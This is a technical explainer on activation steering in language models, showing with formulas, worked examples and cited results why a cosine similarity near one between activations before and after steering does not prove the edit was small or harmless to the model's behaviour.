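# Why a cosine similarity near one after activation steering does not show that the edit was small

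## Activation steering and the cosine check

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it generates text, without changing the weights. Researchers have used it to steer models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment, refusal and other traits, often with a single addition at one layer. The state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so anyone who edits it needs a measure of how much it has changed. One measure is the cosine similarity between the state before and after the edit, which is at most one. Whether a value near one means that the edit was small depends on what these states look like and on what the rest of the model does with them.

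### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and attention layers can also copy it to the vectors of later tokens. A single addition halfway up the stack can therefore affect the computation in every layer above it.

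In most models a normalisation step rescales the vector just before each layer reads it. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes RMSNorm as the dominant form in modern language models. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates, the two operations are

RMSNorm: xᵢ → gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

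LayerNorm: xᵢ → gᵢ · (xᵢ − m) / s

Here gᵢ is a gain that the model learns for each coordinate, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of that one vector. The mean m is not the average over many tokens, which becomes important later. Multiplying x by ten also multiplies RMS(x) by ten, so the output does not change. A layer behind an RMSNorm therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but no information about its length.

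Some models work differently. OLMo 2 normalises only the output of each block, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026), so its layers read the stream at its full length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual vectors per token, which it combines into one d-dimensional input for each layer. Anyone reporting a before-and-after comparison for such a model has to say which vector they compared.

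### Adding a steering vector

In its simplest form, steering replaces the residual-stream vector h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + v

where v is the steering vector. Papers often write v as a coefficient times a direction; here v always means the whole of what enters the stream, coefficient included.

The direction usually comes from contrasting activations on two kinds of prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, where "Yes" shows the behaviour and "No" does not. They ran the model on each question with each answer, recorded the residual stream at the answer token in layer 13, and averaged the activations for each kind of answer over 250 training questions. Their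 steering vector was the difference between the two means, and in most experiments they added it with a coefficient of one.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, built their steering direction in much the same way from 256 pairs of completions, but scaled the difference to length one and chose the coefficient separately. Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction in the residual stream.

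The coefficient alone is a poor guide to the size of an edit, because residual-stream vectors differ greatly in length between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. A vector of length 10 is more than a quarter of the typical activation length in the Llama model but only about 0.6 per cent in the Qwen model. This makes a unitless measure appealing, because anyone can read it the same way on every model.

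### Cosine similarity and the check

The norm of a vector, written ‖x‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product of two vectors, x · y, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals one when they point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and minus one when they point in opposite directions.

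Adding the steering vector v = (1, −1) to the activation h = (3, 4) gives h′ = (4, 3). Both h and h′ have norm 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Yet v has length √2, about 28 per cent of the length of h. Adding v = (3, 4) to h instead gives (6, 8), which has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with h even though the edit is as long as h.

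Ignoring length is more reasonable than this last case suggests. RMSNorm also discards length, so cosine compares something close to the next layer's actual input. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that direction carries most of the content, at least for the traits they studied. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the hidden states of seven models. Probes given only a state's direction did nearly as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its norm stayed near chance.

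The vector's length still matters in later layers, because they add their results to the vector at its full length. If an edit doubles the vector, a later addition of fixed size turns it only about half as far. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva fixed the direction of the steered state and varied only its norm, which left its cosine with the original state unchanged. Under strong steering, a modest increase in norm cut perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8. The cosine was well below one in these cases, but they show that states with the same cosine can differ in how fluently the model continues the text.

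The check uses the raw cosine, which compares h′ with h at the same token and layer, with nothing subtracted from either. Matching tokens takes care during generation because steered and unsteered runs soon produce different words, so token 40 of one has no counterpart in the other. One remedy is to feed both runs the same text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead used a single run, recording the vector just before and just after the addition at each token position of the steered layer, and computed both the cosine and the ratio of the two norms. They used these numbers to find edits with the same geometry so that they could compare the resulting text, not to prove that an edit was mild, and they reported separate measures of coherence alongside them.

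Before-and-after cosines are also used for other kinds of edit. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the hidden state at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with either a random vector or zeros, then tracked the cosine and straight-line distance to the unedited run through the remaining layers. At layer 26 the cosine was about zero in both cases, though for the zero vector this is only a convention, since it has no direction. The distance was 121.8 for the random vector and 86.2 for the zeros, against an original norm of 86.2. Readers can therefore tell the two replacements apart by their distances, but not by the cosines alone.

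*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using the cosine as a test of how contained an edit is. The researchers steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by strengthening or weakening single features of a sparse autoencoder, and their measures of side effects included the cosine between the hidden states before and after steering. They write that a value close to one indicates that the intervention disturbs the final hidden state only minimally, and that it implies the effect stays largely within the intended direction. Unlike the check at the edited layer, they took this cosine at the last layer, where the difference between the states already includes the effects of the layers in between. Alongside the cosine, they also reported the change in perplexity, the change in the entropy (the spread) of the next-token probabilities, and the share of positions where the model's top prediction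 stayed the same.

Their results give some reason to want those other measures. Zeng and colleagues doubled the strength of the intervention and reported how many times worse each measure became, for their own autoencoder and for four other designs:

| Design | Perplexity ratio | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 1.60× | 2.08× |
| TopK | 4.34× | 2.15× |
| RouteSAE | 1.98× | 2.52× |
| ReLU | 1.67× | 3.04× |
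| Gated | 1.67× | 3.04× |

The last column presumably tracks how far the cosine falls below one, since a cosine that doubled or tripled under a stronger edit would not be getting worse. ScopeSAE does best on both measures, but the two measures rank the other designs differently. TopK is second best by cosine and by far the worst by perplexity, while ReLU and Gated do worst by cosine and nearly match ScopeSAE by perplexity. These figures are growth rates, and the paper does not give the cosines behind them, so we cannot use them to compare the designs at any one strength.

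### Comparing two steering vectors is another matter

Most cosines in the steering literature measure something other than the change steering makes to an activation, such as the similarity between two steering vectors. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for organisational values such as integrity and accountability. When they contrasted responses that follow all the relevant values with responses that violate them, the cosines between the vectors were 0.91 to 0.94, and the vectors had mostly picked up a general tendency to comply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares vectors for the same trait built by two methods and reports average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in most cases, with 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model.

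The cosine between two steering vectors does not involve the original activation h. A high value means that the vectors point in similar directions, whatever their lengths. For example, v and 100v have a cosine of one. The before-and-after check compares h with h + v, which both contain h. If h is much longer than v, this shared part is enough to bring the cosine close to one. A cosine of 0.95 may therefore be less informative about the states before and after steering than about two steering vectors.

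Even between steering vectors, cosine predicts behaviour only loosely. Braun and colleagues trained vectors for the same behaviours with seven styles of prompt. The pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors performed about equally well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour shifts others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and found that the similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the pattern. Neither result bears directly on the before-and-after check, and arguments for or against one comparison do not carry over to the other.

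### From the number to the conclusion

Anyone who concludes from a raw cosine near one that a steering edit did little relies on three premises:

1. A cosine near one means that h′ and h are nearly the same vector.
2. If h′ and h are nearly the same vector, the edit was small.
3. A small edit changes the model's behaviour little.

A cosine near one does not show that the vector barely changed. In the example where (3, 4) became (6, 8), the cosine was exactly one, but the vector doubled in length. Steering vectors rarely lie exactly along the activation they are added to, though, so the practical question is how long v can be, relative to h, while the cosine stays near one. We can answer this using the geometry of vector addition, which comes next.

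Calling an edit small because it leaves nearly the same vector requires a standard for what counts as small. Suppose the activations for a soup recipe and a tenancy agreement, at the same layer, have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Then an edit that leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the original and edited activations may have changed them as much as swapping one text for the other would. Whether real activations are this similar is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the average direction they share and on a few coordinates with very large values. Researchers can try to set a standard by subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine, or by comparing the edit with how much activations ordinarily vary.

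No measurement at the edited layer can show that steering barely changed the model's behaviour, because that depends on how later layers respond to the edit. They may respond strongly to a small rotation of the activation vector in one direction and hardly at all to a larger rotation in another. Testing for a change in behaviour requires running the rest of the model and comparing later activations, next-token probabilities and generated text with and without the edit.

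## What cosine measures when a vector is added

When steering adds a single vector, the raw cosine depends only on the steering vector's length relative to the activation's and the angle between the two. The model, the number of coordinates and the meaning of the steering direction affect the cosine only through that relative length and angle. We can therefore work out in advance which edits will leave a cosine near one.

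### The formula

Let ρ be the relative edit length, the norm of v divided by the norm of h, and let φ be the angle between v and h. The norm of h here is that of the activation at the token in question, not an average over tokens. By the definition of the angle, h · v = ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cos φ, which equals ‖h‖² ρ cos φ. Expanding h′ = h + v then gives

h · h′ = h · h + h · v = ‖h‖² (1 + ρ cos φ)

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · v + ‖v‖² = ‖h‖² (1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

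Dividing the dot product by ‖h‖ ‖h′‖ cancels every factor of ‖h‖:

cos(h, h′) = (1 + ρ cos φ) / √(1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

In the earlier example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, −1), ρ cos φ is −0.04 and ρ² is 0.08. The numerator is 0.96 and the denominator is 1, so the cosine is 0.96, as before.

If v is perpendicular to h, then cos φ = 0 and the formula simplifies to 1/√(1 + ρ²). This is a useful default because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Steering vectors are not random, so φ still needs to be measured, but the perpendicular formula can fit real edits well. For one strong edit, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64, which matches the formula's prediction of 1/1.57 ≈ 0.64.

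| Relative edit length ρ | Cosine if v is perpendicular to h | Angle between h and h′ | Lowest cosine at any φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 2.9° | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 11.3° | 0.980 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 16.7° | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 0.866 |

Adding a vector a fifth as long as the activation leaves a cosine similarity of at least about 0.98 between the original and edited activations, whichever way the added vector points. If it is perpendicular to the original activation, the edit rotates the activation by about 11 degrees.

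The last column follows from geometry. Edits of a given length put the tip of h′ on a sphere of radius ρ‖h‖ around the tip of h. When ρ is below 1, the line from the origin to the sphere that makes the largest angle with h is tangent to the sphere. This line, the radius it meets and h form a right triangle in which the sine of that angle is ρ, so the cosine cannot fall below √(1 − ρ²). It reaches this minimum when cos φ = −ρ, meaning that v points partly backwards along h. When ρ exceeds 1, the sphere surrounds the origin and h′ can point in any direction.

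The cosine also falls very slowly at first. For a short edit, the angle between h and h′ is about ρ sin φ in radians, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. The loss of cosine is therefore

1 − cos(h, h′) ≈ ρ² sin²φ / 2

Halving the edit quarters the loss in cosine. For example, going from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 0.05 reduces the loss from 0.0050 to 0.0012. Rounded to two decimals, the cosine is 1.00 for any perpendicular edit up to about 10 per cent of the activation's length. The angle is easier to read in this range because it roughly doubles when the edit doubles.

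### Working back from a cosine to an edit

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees. If v is perpendicular to h, the edit is then about 14 per cent as long as the activation, even though 0.99 looks like a change of one per cent. Under the same condition, a cosine of 0.999 (2.6 degrees) corresponds to an edit about 4.5 per cent as long as the activation, and a cosine of 0.95 (18.2 degrees) to one about 33 per cent as long.

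If we don't know φ, we can calculate only a minimum length for the edit from the cosine. The cosine cannot fall below √(1 − ρ²), so an edit that leaves a positive cosine c must be at least √(1 − c²) times as long as h. A cosine of 0.99 therefore means that the edit was at least 14 per cent as long as the activation. It sets no maximum, so it cannot show that the edit was short.

To see why there is no upper limit, split v into a part along h and a part p perpendicular to it, so that v = a·h + p. The steered state is then (1 + a)h + p, and for a above −1 the angle θ between the two states satisfies

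tan θ = ‖p‖ / ((1 + a) ‖h‖)

The parallel part does not rotate the activation by itself, but when a is positive it lengthens the activation, so the same perpendicular part rotates it less. Suppose v is as long as h and points 16.2 degrees away from it. The sum lies halfway between them, 8.1 degrees from h, so the cosine is 0.99 even though the edit nearly doubles the activation's norm. The perpendicular part of v is 28 per cent of h's length, twice the 14 per cent that would give the same cosine with no parallel part.

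If the added vector has no component perpendicular to the activation, the cosine is exactly one whether the edit makes the activation ten times longer or shrinks it to a tenth of its length. This can happen because addition does not keep the length fixed. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) proposes steering by rotation in a two-dimensional plane, which preserves the norm. For such rotations, the cosine equals 1 − ρ²/2, so it determines the relative edit length ρ.

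For ordinary addition, one more number is enough. If n is the norm of h′ divided by the norm of h, and c is the raw cosine, then

ρ² = 1 + n² − 2nc

Reporting both the cosine and the norm ratio at each token lets readers calculate the length of the edit relative to h, including the part parallel to h.

### Does a change in length matter?

There is a good case for ignoring the part of the added vector parallel to the original activation. In most models, RMSNorm or LayerNorm cancels a change of scale before the next layer, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability. If steering doubles the activation at every token, the next attention or feed-forward step receives nearly the same input and adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream.

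Suppose steering doubles the length of a vector h from 10 to 20 without changing its direction, and the next step adds the same perpendicular vector u, of length 3, in both the steered and unsteered runs. Adding u turns the stream by 16.7 degrees in the unsteered run but by only 8.5 degrees in the steered run. The cosine between the two runs was exactly one at the edit, but it is 0.99 after this addition because the change in length has led to a change in direction. The following step now reads a different direction and may compute something different. If the change in length comes after the last layer, however, the final normalisation that most models apply before predicting the next token removes it.

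Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared stretching with rotation. They edited the hidden states of Pythia-410M, a small model that uses LayerNorm, at every token in eight consecutive layers. One edit rotated each state in a random direction while keeping its norm, and the other lengthened or shortened it while keeping its direction. They sized both edits to move each state the same straight-line distance, then measured the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on 281 sentences from Wikipedia.

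At the smallest distance, 1 unit where typical norms are 15 to 25, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and stretching raised it by only 0.009. At a distance of 5, rotation raised it by 3.76 and stretching by 0.70. The 0.70 increase doubles the perplexity, although each stretch on its own has a raw cosine of exactly one. The gap between the edited and unedited runs also kept growing after the last stretch, from 12.7 units at layer 15 to 38.9 at the final layer.

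The results for grammar were the opposite. Vardhan and Teja tested whether the model preferred sentences with correct subject-verb agreement, which it did 89.5 per cent of the time without any edit. At a distance of 5, stretching reduced accuracy to 69.1 per cent, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9 per cent. Rotation's small effect on grammar is surprising, since it nearly doubled the loss. The test covered only 200 sentence pairs.

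The loss result held in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, but not in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. There, small stretches did about five times as much damage as rotations of equal size. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but RMSNorm discards length just as LayerNorm does, so that explanation is incomplete at best. The experiments used small models and repeated edits, so they provide little evidence of how much one addition would affect a large model. They do show that a change of length can't be assumed to be harmless.

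### Separating angle from length in steering

Aparin and Gaintseva studied the same question with real steering directions. They compared six methods on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering at a layer three-quarters of the way up each model. The four datasets were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. In the table, s is the steering direction scaled to length one, and γ is a target for the cosine between the steered state and s. The raw cosine instead compares the steered state with the original.

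| Method | What it does to h | What is the same for every token | Norm of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Adds a multiple of s | The multiple | Can change |
| Renormalised addition | Adds a multiple of s, then restores the norm | The multiple | Kept |
| Matched addition | Adds enough of s to reach the target | γ | Can change |
| Spherical steering | Rotates h to the target | γ | Kept |
| Additive spherical steering | Rotates h towards s by a fixed angle | The angle | Kept |
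| Spherical steering with norm scaling | Rotates h to the target, then multiplies it by β | γ and β | β times the original |

In the probe experiment described earlier, removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 81.6 per cent on the full state, 81.1 per cent on its direction and 53.8 per cent on its norm alone. Norm-only probes scored between 45 and 58 per cent across all combinations.

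A probe measures what a simple classifier can read from a state, which may differ from what later layers use. Vardhan and Teja found that direction alone was nearly as good as the full state for identifying parts of speech, yet stretching damaged subject-verb agreement more. The steering results are therefore the better test of whether length matters.

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of length by using spherical steering with norm scaling and varying β from 0.9 to 1.2 at each value of γ. Changing β alters neither γ nor the raw cosine. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages relative to the unsteered model, and the change in the task score, such as the share of truthful answers or positive reviews. The raw cosines below come from the formula √(1 − γ²), not from their paper. The formula holds if h starts out perpendicular to s.

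| γ | Approximate raw cosine | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.0 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task score change, β = 1.0 | Task score change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

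At γ = 0.7, making the steered state 20 per cent longer raised the task score by little more than a point and produced the 1.8-fold drop in perplexity mentioned earlier, but perplexity was still 83.5 times that of the unsteered model. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the trait and norm controls stability. At γ = 0.1 and 0.3, where the raw cosine is plausibly near one, the same change in norm made almost no difference. The study did not test larger changes, such as a doubling.

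Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the improvement occurs because a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the trait. Another possible explanation is that later layers receive a badly rotated state and may add unsuitable outputs to the residual stream, which change the direction of a longer vector less. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Two other comparisons in the study also isolate length, but their results conflict. For each state, matched addition and spherical steering produce the same direction and differ only in norm. At high γ, matched addition, which allows the norm to grow, had much lower perplexity than spherical steering. Plain and renormalised addition with the same multiple of s also differ only in norm, but they behaved almost identically. For ordinary additive steering with one fixed coefficient, the change in length may therefore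 matter less than the norm-scaling results suggest.

In the table, steering to γ = 0.3 raised perplexity by 71 per cent, yet the raw cosine was still about 0.95 if the assumption about the starting angle is roughly right. Aparin and Gaintseva also held both γ and the norm fixed and turned the rest of the vector by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Random turns raised perplexity by 15 to 21 per cent, while turns along the directions in which activations vary most raised it by 32 to 43 per cent. The raw cosine is the same for all these turns, since they differ only in which perpendicular direction they use. Each range rests on only two completed combinations, but the difference is consistent with equal angles having unequal effects.

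### A high cosine does not require similar activations

The cosine between an activation h and its steered version h′ is high whenever the added vector is short relative to h, because h′ still contains h. Adding a vector 10 per cent as long as h leaves a cosine of at least 0.995. This would be true even if activations for different texts pointed evenly in all directions, with an average cosine of zero between them. A high before-and-after cosine therefore does not require anisotropy, the tendency of activations for unrelated inputs to point in similar directions, which is often the focus of discussions of cosine similarity in language models.

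Adding the same vector can therefore give different cosines depending on the length of the activation. At the average norms given earlier, a perpendicular vector of length 10 would give a cosine of about 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.99998 in Qwen3-1.7B, only because the Qwen activation is longer.

Like steering, each of the model's own layers adds a vector to the stream. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine between each layer's input and output and found that it tends to be higher in models that normalise before each layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between successive late layers and classes such layers as idle.

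The residual stream's growth in length helps explain these values. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that when layers only add to the stream, its length should grow with depth. In an idealised stream, every addition has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything before it. After 4 additions the stream has length 2, so the next one has ρ = 0.5 and leaves a cosine of 0.89. After 25 additions the stream has length 5, and an addition of the same length leaves a cosine of 0.98. In trained models, later additions can be longer, which offsets this effect, so real cosines need not follow the pattern closely.

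Men and colleagues took a high cosine to mean that a layer contributes little, and tested this by deleting the layers with the highest cosines. The results mostly support them. In Llama 2 13B, removing 10 of the 40 layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 55.0 to 52.2 per cent. Llama 2 7B kept 86 per cent of its average score over 13 benchmarks after losing about 27 per cent of the model, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Each deleted layer had turned the residual stream only slightly, but together they were essential for writing summaries.

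## How a shared mean direction raises cosine

The raw cosine depends on the steering vector's length relative to the activation's, so anything that lengthens the activation raises the cosine, even if it is unrelated to the text the model is reading. In many language models, a large part of every activation is the same for all texts. This shared part adds length without distinguishing one text from another, so the cosine can stay near one even when the edit is large relative to the part that varies between texts.

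### The shared part and the input-specific part

Take many tokens from ordinary text, record the residual-stream vector h for each of them at one layer, and average the results. This average is the mean activation μ, and any single activation can be written as

h = μ + x

where x is whatever sets this activation apart from the average. The split depends on the reference set. Averaging over nothing but tenancy agreements would move everything that tenancy agreements have in common into μ.

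LayerNorm leaves most of μ in place because it subtracts a single number, the mean m, from every coordinate, while μ has a different value in each. RMSNorm subtracts nothing.

Suppose h has norm 100 and μ has norm 95. If x is perpendicular to μ, its norm is √(100² − 95²), or about 31. Now add a steering vector v of length 14, perpendicular to both μ and x. The raw cosine is

h · h′ = ‖μ‖² + ‖x‖² = 9,025 + 975 = 10,000

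‖h′‖ = √(10,000 + 196) ≈ 101

cos(h, h′) = 10,000 / (100 × 100.98) ≈ 0.990

More than 90 per cent of the dot product comes from μ, which would be there whatever the model was reading. Taking μ out of both vectors leaves x and x + v:

cos(x, x + v) = 975 / (31.2 × 34.2) ≈ 0.91

The edit is 14 per cent as long as h but 45 per cent as long as x. Removing the shared part increases the angle between the states before and after steering from 8 degrees to 24 degrees.

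The formula for the raw cosine still holds here, and the mean raises the cosine by making ρ small. The value 0.990 correctly describes the next layer's input, because that layer receives the whole of h, including μ, and h has turned by only 8 degrees. But any difference in how the layer responds to different texts must come from differences in x, and v is nearly half as long as x.

### Anisotropy

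A large shared part also produces anisotropy, because it tilts all activations in the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures anisotropy as the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words from different contexts. This average would be zero if activations pointed evenly in all directions.

The average cosine and the mean are two views of the same thing. Scale every activation to length one, and call the results u₁, u₂ and so on. The cosine between two of them is then their dot product, and the average dot product over all pairs, counting each vector's pairing with itself, is

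average of uᵢ · uⱼ = (average of u) · (average of u) = ‖average of u‖²

In a large sample, self-pairings have little effect on the average cosine. If the activations also start with similar lengths, the average cosine between unrelated inputs is roughly (‖μ‖ / ‖h‖)². In the example, this is 0.95², or about 0.90.

In every row of the table, h has norm 100 and the perpendicular edit has length 14, so the raw cosine is 0.990. Only the size of the mean changes from row to row.

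| Norm of μ | Approximate cosine between unrelated inputs | Norm of x | Edit length relative to x | Cosine with μ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 14% | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 87 | 16% | 0.987 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 60 | 23% | 0.974 |
| 90 | 0.81 | 44 | 32% | 0.952 |
| 95 | 0.90 | 31 | 45% | 0.912 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 14 | 99% | 0.710 |

A mean half as long as the activation barely distorts the cosine. The distortion becomes serious only when the mean makes up most of the activation's length, and then it grows quickly. Between the last two rows, μ lengthens by 4 per cent and x shrinks by more than half.

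*IsoScore* (2021) shows that average cosine depends heavily on the mean of the data, so subtracting the mean makes almost any cloud of points look evenly spread, even one stretched along a single line. A high average cosine indicates a shared offset, but a low one does not show that the activations vary equally in all directions. The average also does not show how the offset is distributed across coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces most of the cosine between unrelated tokens to a handful of coordinates, which the next section discusses.

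### How large the offset is

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the offset at each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B. They ran web text through each model and averaged the activations for each of the text's 1,000 most frequent token types, such as "was" or "October", over all its occurrences. This gave 1,000 points per layer. They measured the norm of the mean of these points and the average distance of a point from that mean.

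The table shows some of their layers. Layer 0 is the state before the first transformer layer. The last column estimates the cosine between two randomly chosen types as 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance divided by the norm. This column does not come from their paper.

| Model and layer | Norm of the mean | Average distance from it | Distance ÷ norm | Estimated cosine between types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
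| GPT-2, layer 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2, layer 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, layer 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
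| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

In the middle of both models, the shared part is about as long as the part specific to a token type, or longer, but it is well short of the 95 per cent in the worked example. GPT-2 comes close to that figure only at the very end. Removing the mean would therefore make an edit in the middle of these models look larger, but not several times larger.

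These figures probably overstate the offset for individual tokens. Averaging all occurrences of "was" cancels the differences between them, so single activations lie further from the mean than the table suggests. Those differences are large. Adler and colleagues found that token type accounts for only about half of the variance at layer 4 of Gemma-2. Ethayarajh used single words rather than averages, and reported an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost one in the last layer. The agreement with the table in the middle layers is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the two studies sampled words differently.

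The 95 per cent in the worked example also occurs in a real model. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups in a way that mirrors how they answer surveys. The prompts described a survey respondent by two attributes, such as race and religion, in 169 combinations, and Robbani recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. The norm of the mean of these vectors was 0.950 times their average norm, which would put the typical cosine between two groups at about 0.90. Robbani does not tie the ratio to one layer, but at layer 17 the median cosine between groups was 0.90.

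Mistral-7B may not have a larger offset than Gemma-2 in general, because Robbani's prompts shared a template and differed in only a few words. The mean therefore contains everything the model represents about that template, as well as whatever is common to all text. A researcher who steers on one narrow kind of prompt would see the same effect.

A much more extreme case comes from Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention like a transformer. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) fed Mamba-130M ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets, and compared its states after the last word. The average cosine was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. They then trained a small classifier on such states to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and it put all 1,043 test sentences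 in the same class.

The exact figure is less certain than its four decimals imply. Wagh and Singh also report 0.9992 for the final states on a different, larger set of sentences. For another vector, an average of the model's outputs, they report 0.453 on the ten sentences and 0.9966 on the larger set, a wide gap that they leave unexplained. A Mamba state is also not a residual stream, so the result is not direct evidence about steering transformers. It does show that a high cosine can mean little, since two unrelated sentences at 0.9992 are 2.3 degrees apart. An edit that left a raw cosine of 0.99 would turn the state by 8.1 degrees, more than three times as far.

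### Unrelated inputs as a yardstick

A before-and-after cosine should be compared with a baseline, and the obvious one is the cosine between unrelated inputs at the same layer. Ethayarajh made this argument about cosines between uses of the same word in different contexts. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses would mean that context had changed the word's activation very little, but if two random words averaged 0.99, it would mean that the two uses were less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore computed the average for random words at every layer and subtracted it from each score.

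For steering, a ratio is easier to read than a difference:

(1 − raw cosine of the edit) / (1 − average cosine between unrelated inputs)

If two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.90, the gap between them is 0.10. An edit with a raw cosine of 0.99 moves the activation 0.01 away from one, which is a tenth of that gap. The same edit covers 2.5 per cent of the gap if unrelated inputs score 0.60, as in the middle of GPT-2, and all of it if they score 0.99.

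The ratio of a tenth understates the edit, because 1 − cosine grows with the square of the distance. The edit turns the activation by 8.1 degrees, nearly a third of the 25.8 degrees between unrelated inputs. The lengths in the worked example give the same result. Two unrelated inputs, each with its own x of length 31, are about 44 apart, and the edit has length 14. Reporting the ratio of angles next to the ratio of 1 − cosine values would avoid understating the edit.

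The choice of pairs affects the result. The activations for the unrelated inputs have to come from the layer being steered, because anisotropy varies so much with depth. The inputs should also resemble the tokens being steered. If the edit applies only to the last token of a chat prompt, random tokens from web articles are a poor comparison.

Unrelated inputs are also a lenient standard, because an edit can change what an activation represents while moving it much less than a switch from soup recipes to tenancy agreements would. In Robbani's data at layer 17, any two groups defined by the same pair of attributes had a cosine of at least 0.88, even though two respondents within one such set could differ in both age group and party. Anyone judging whether an edit is small compared with that kind of change should use pairs of prompts that differ in the same way.

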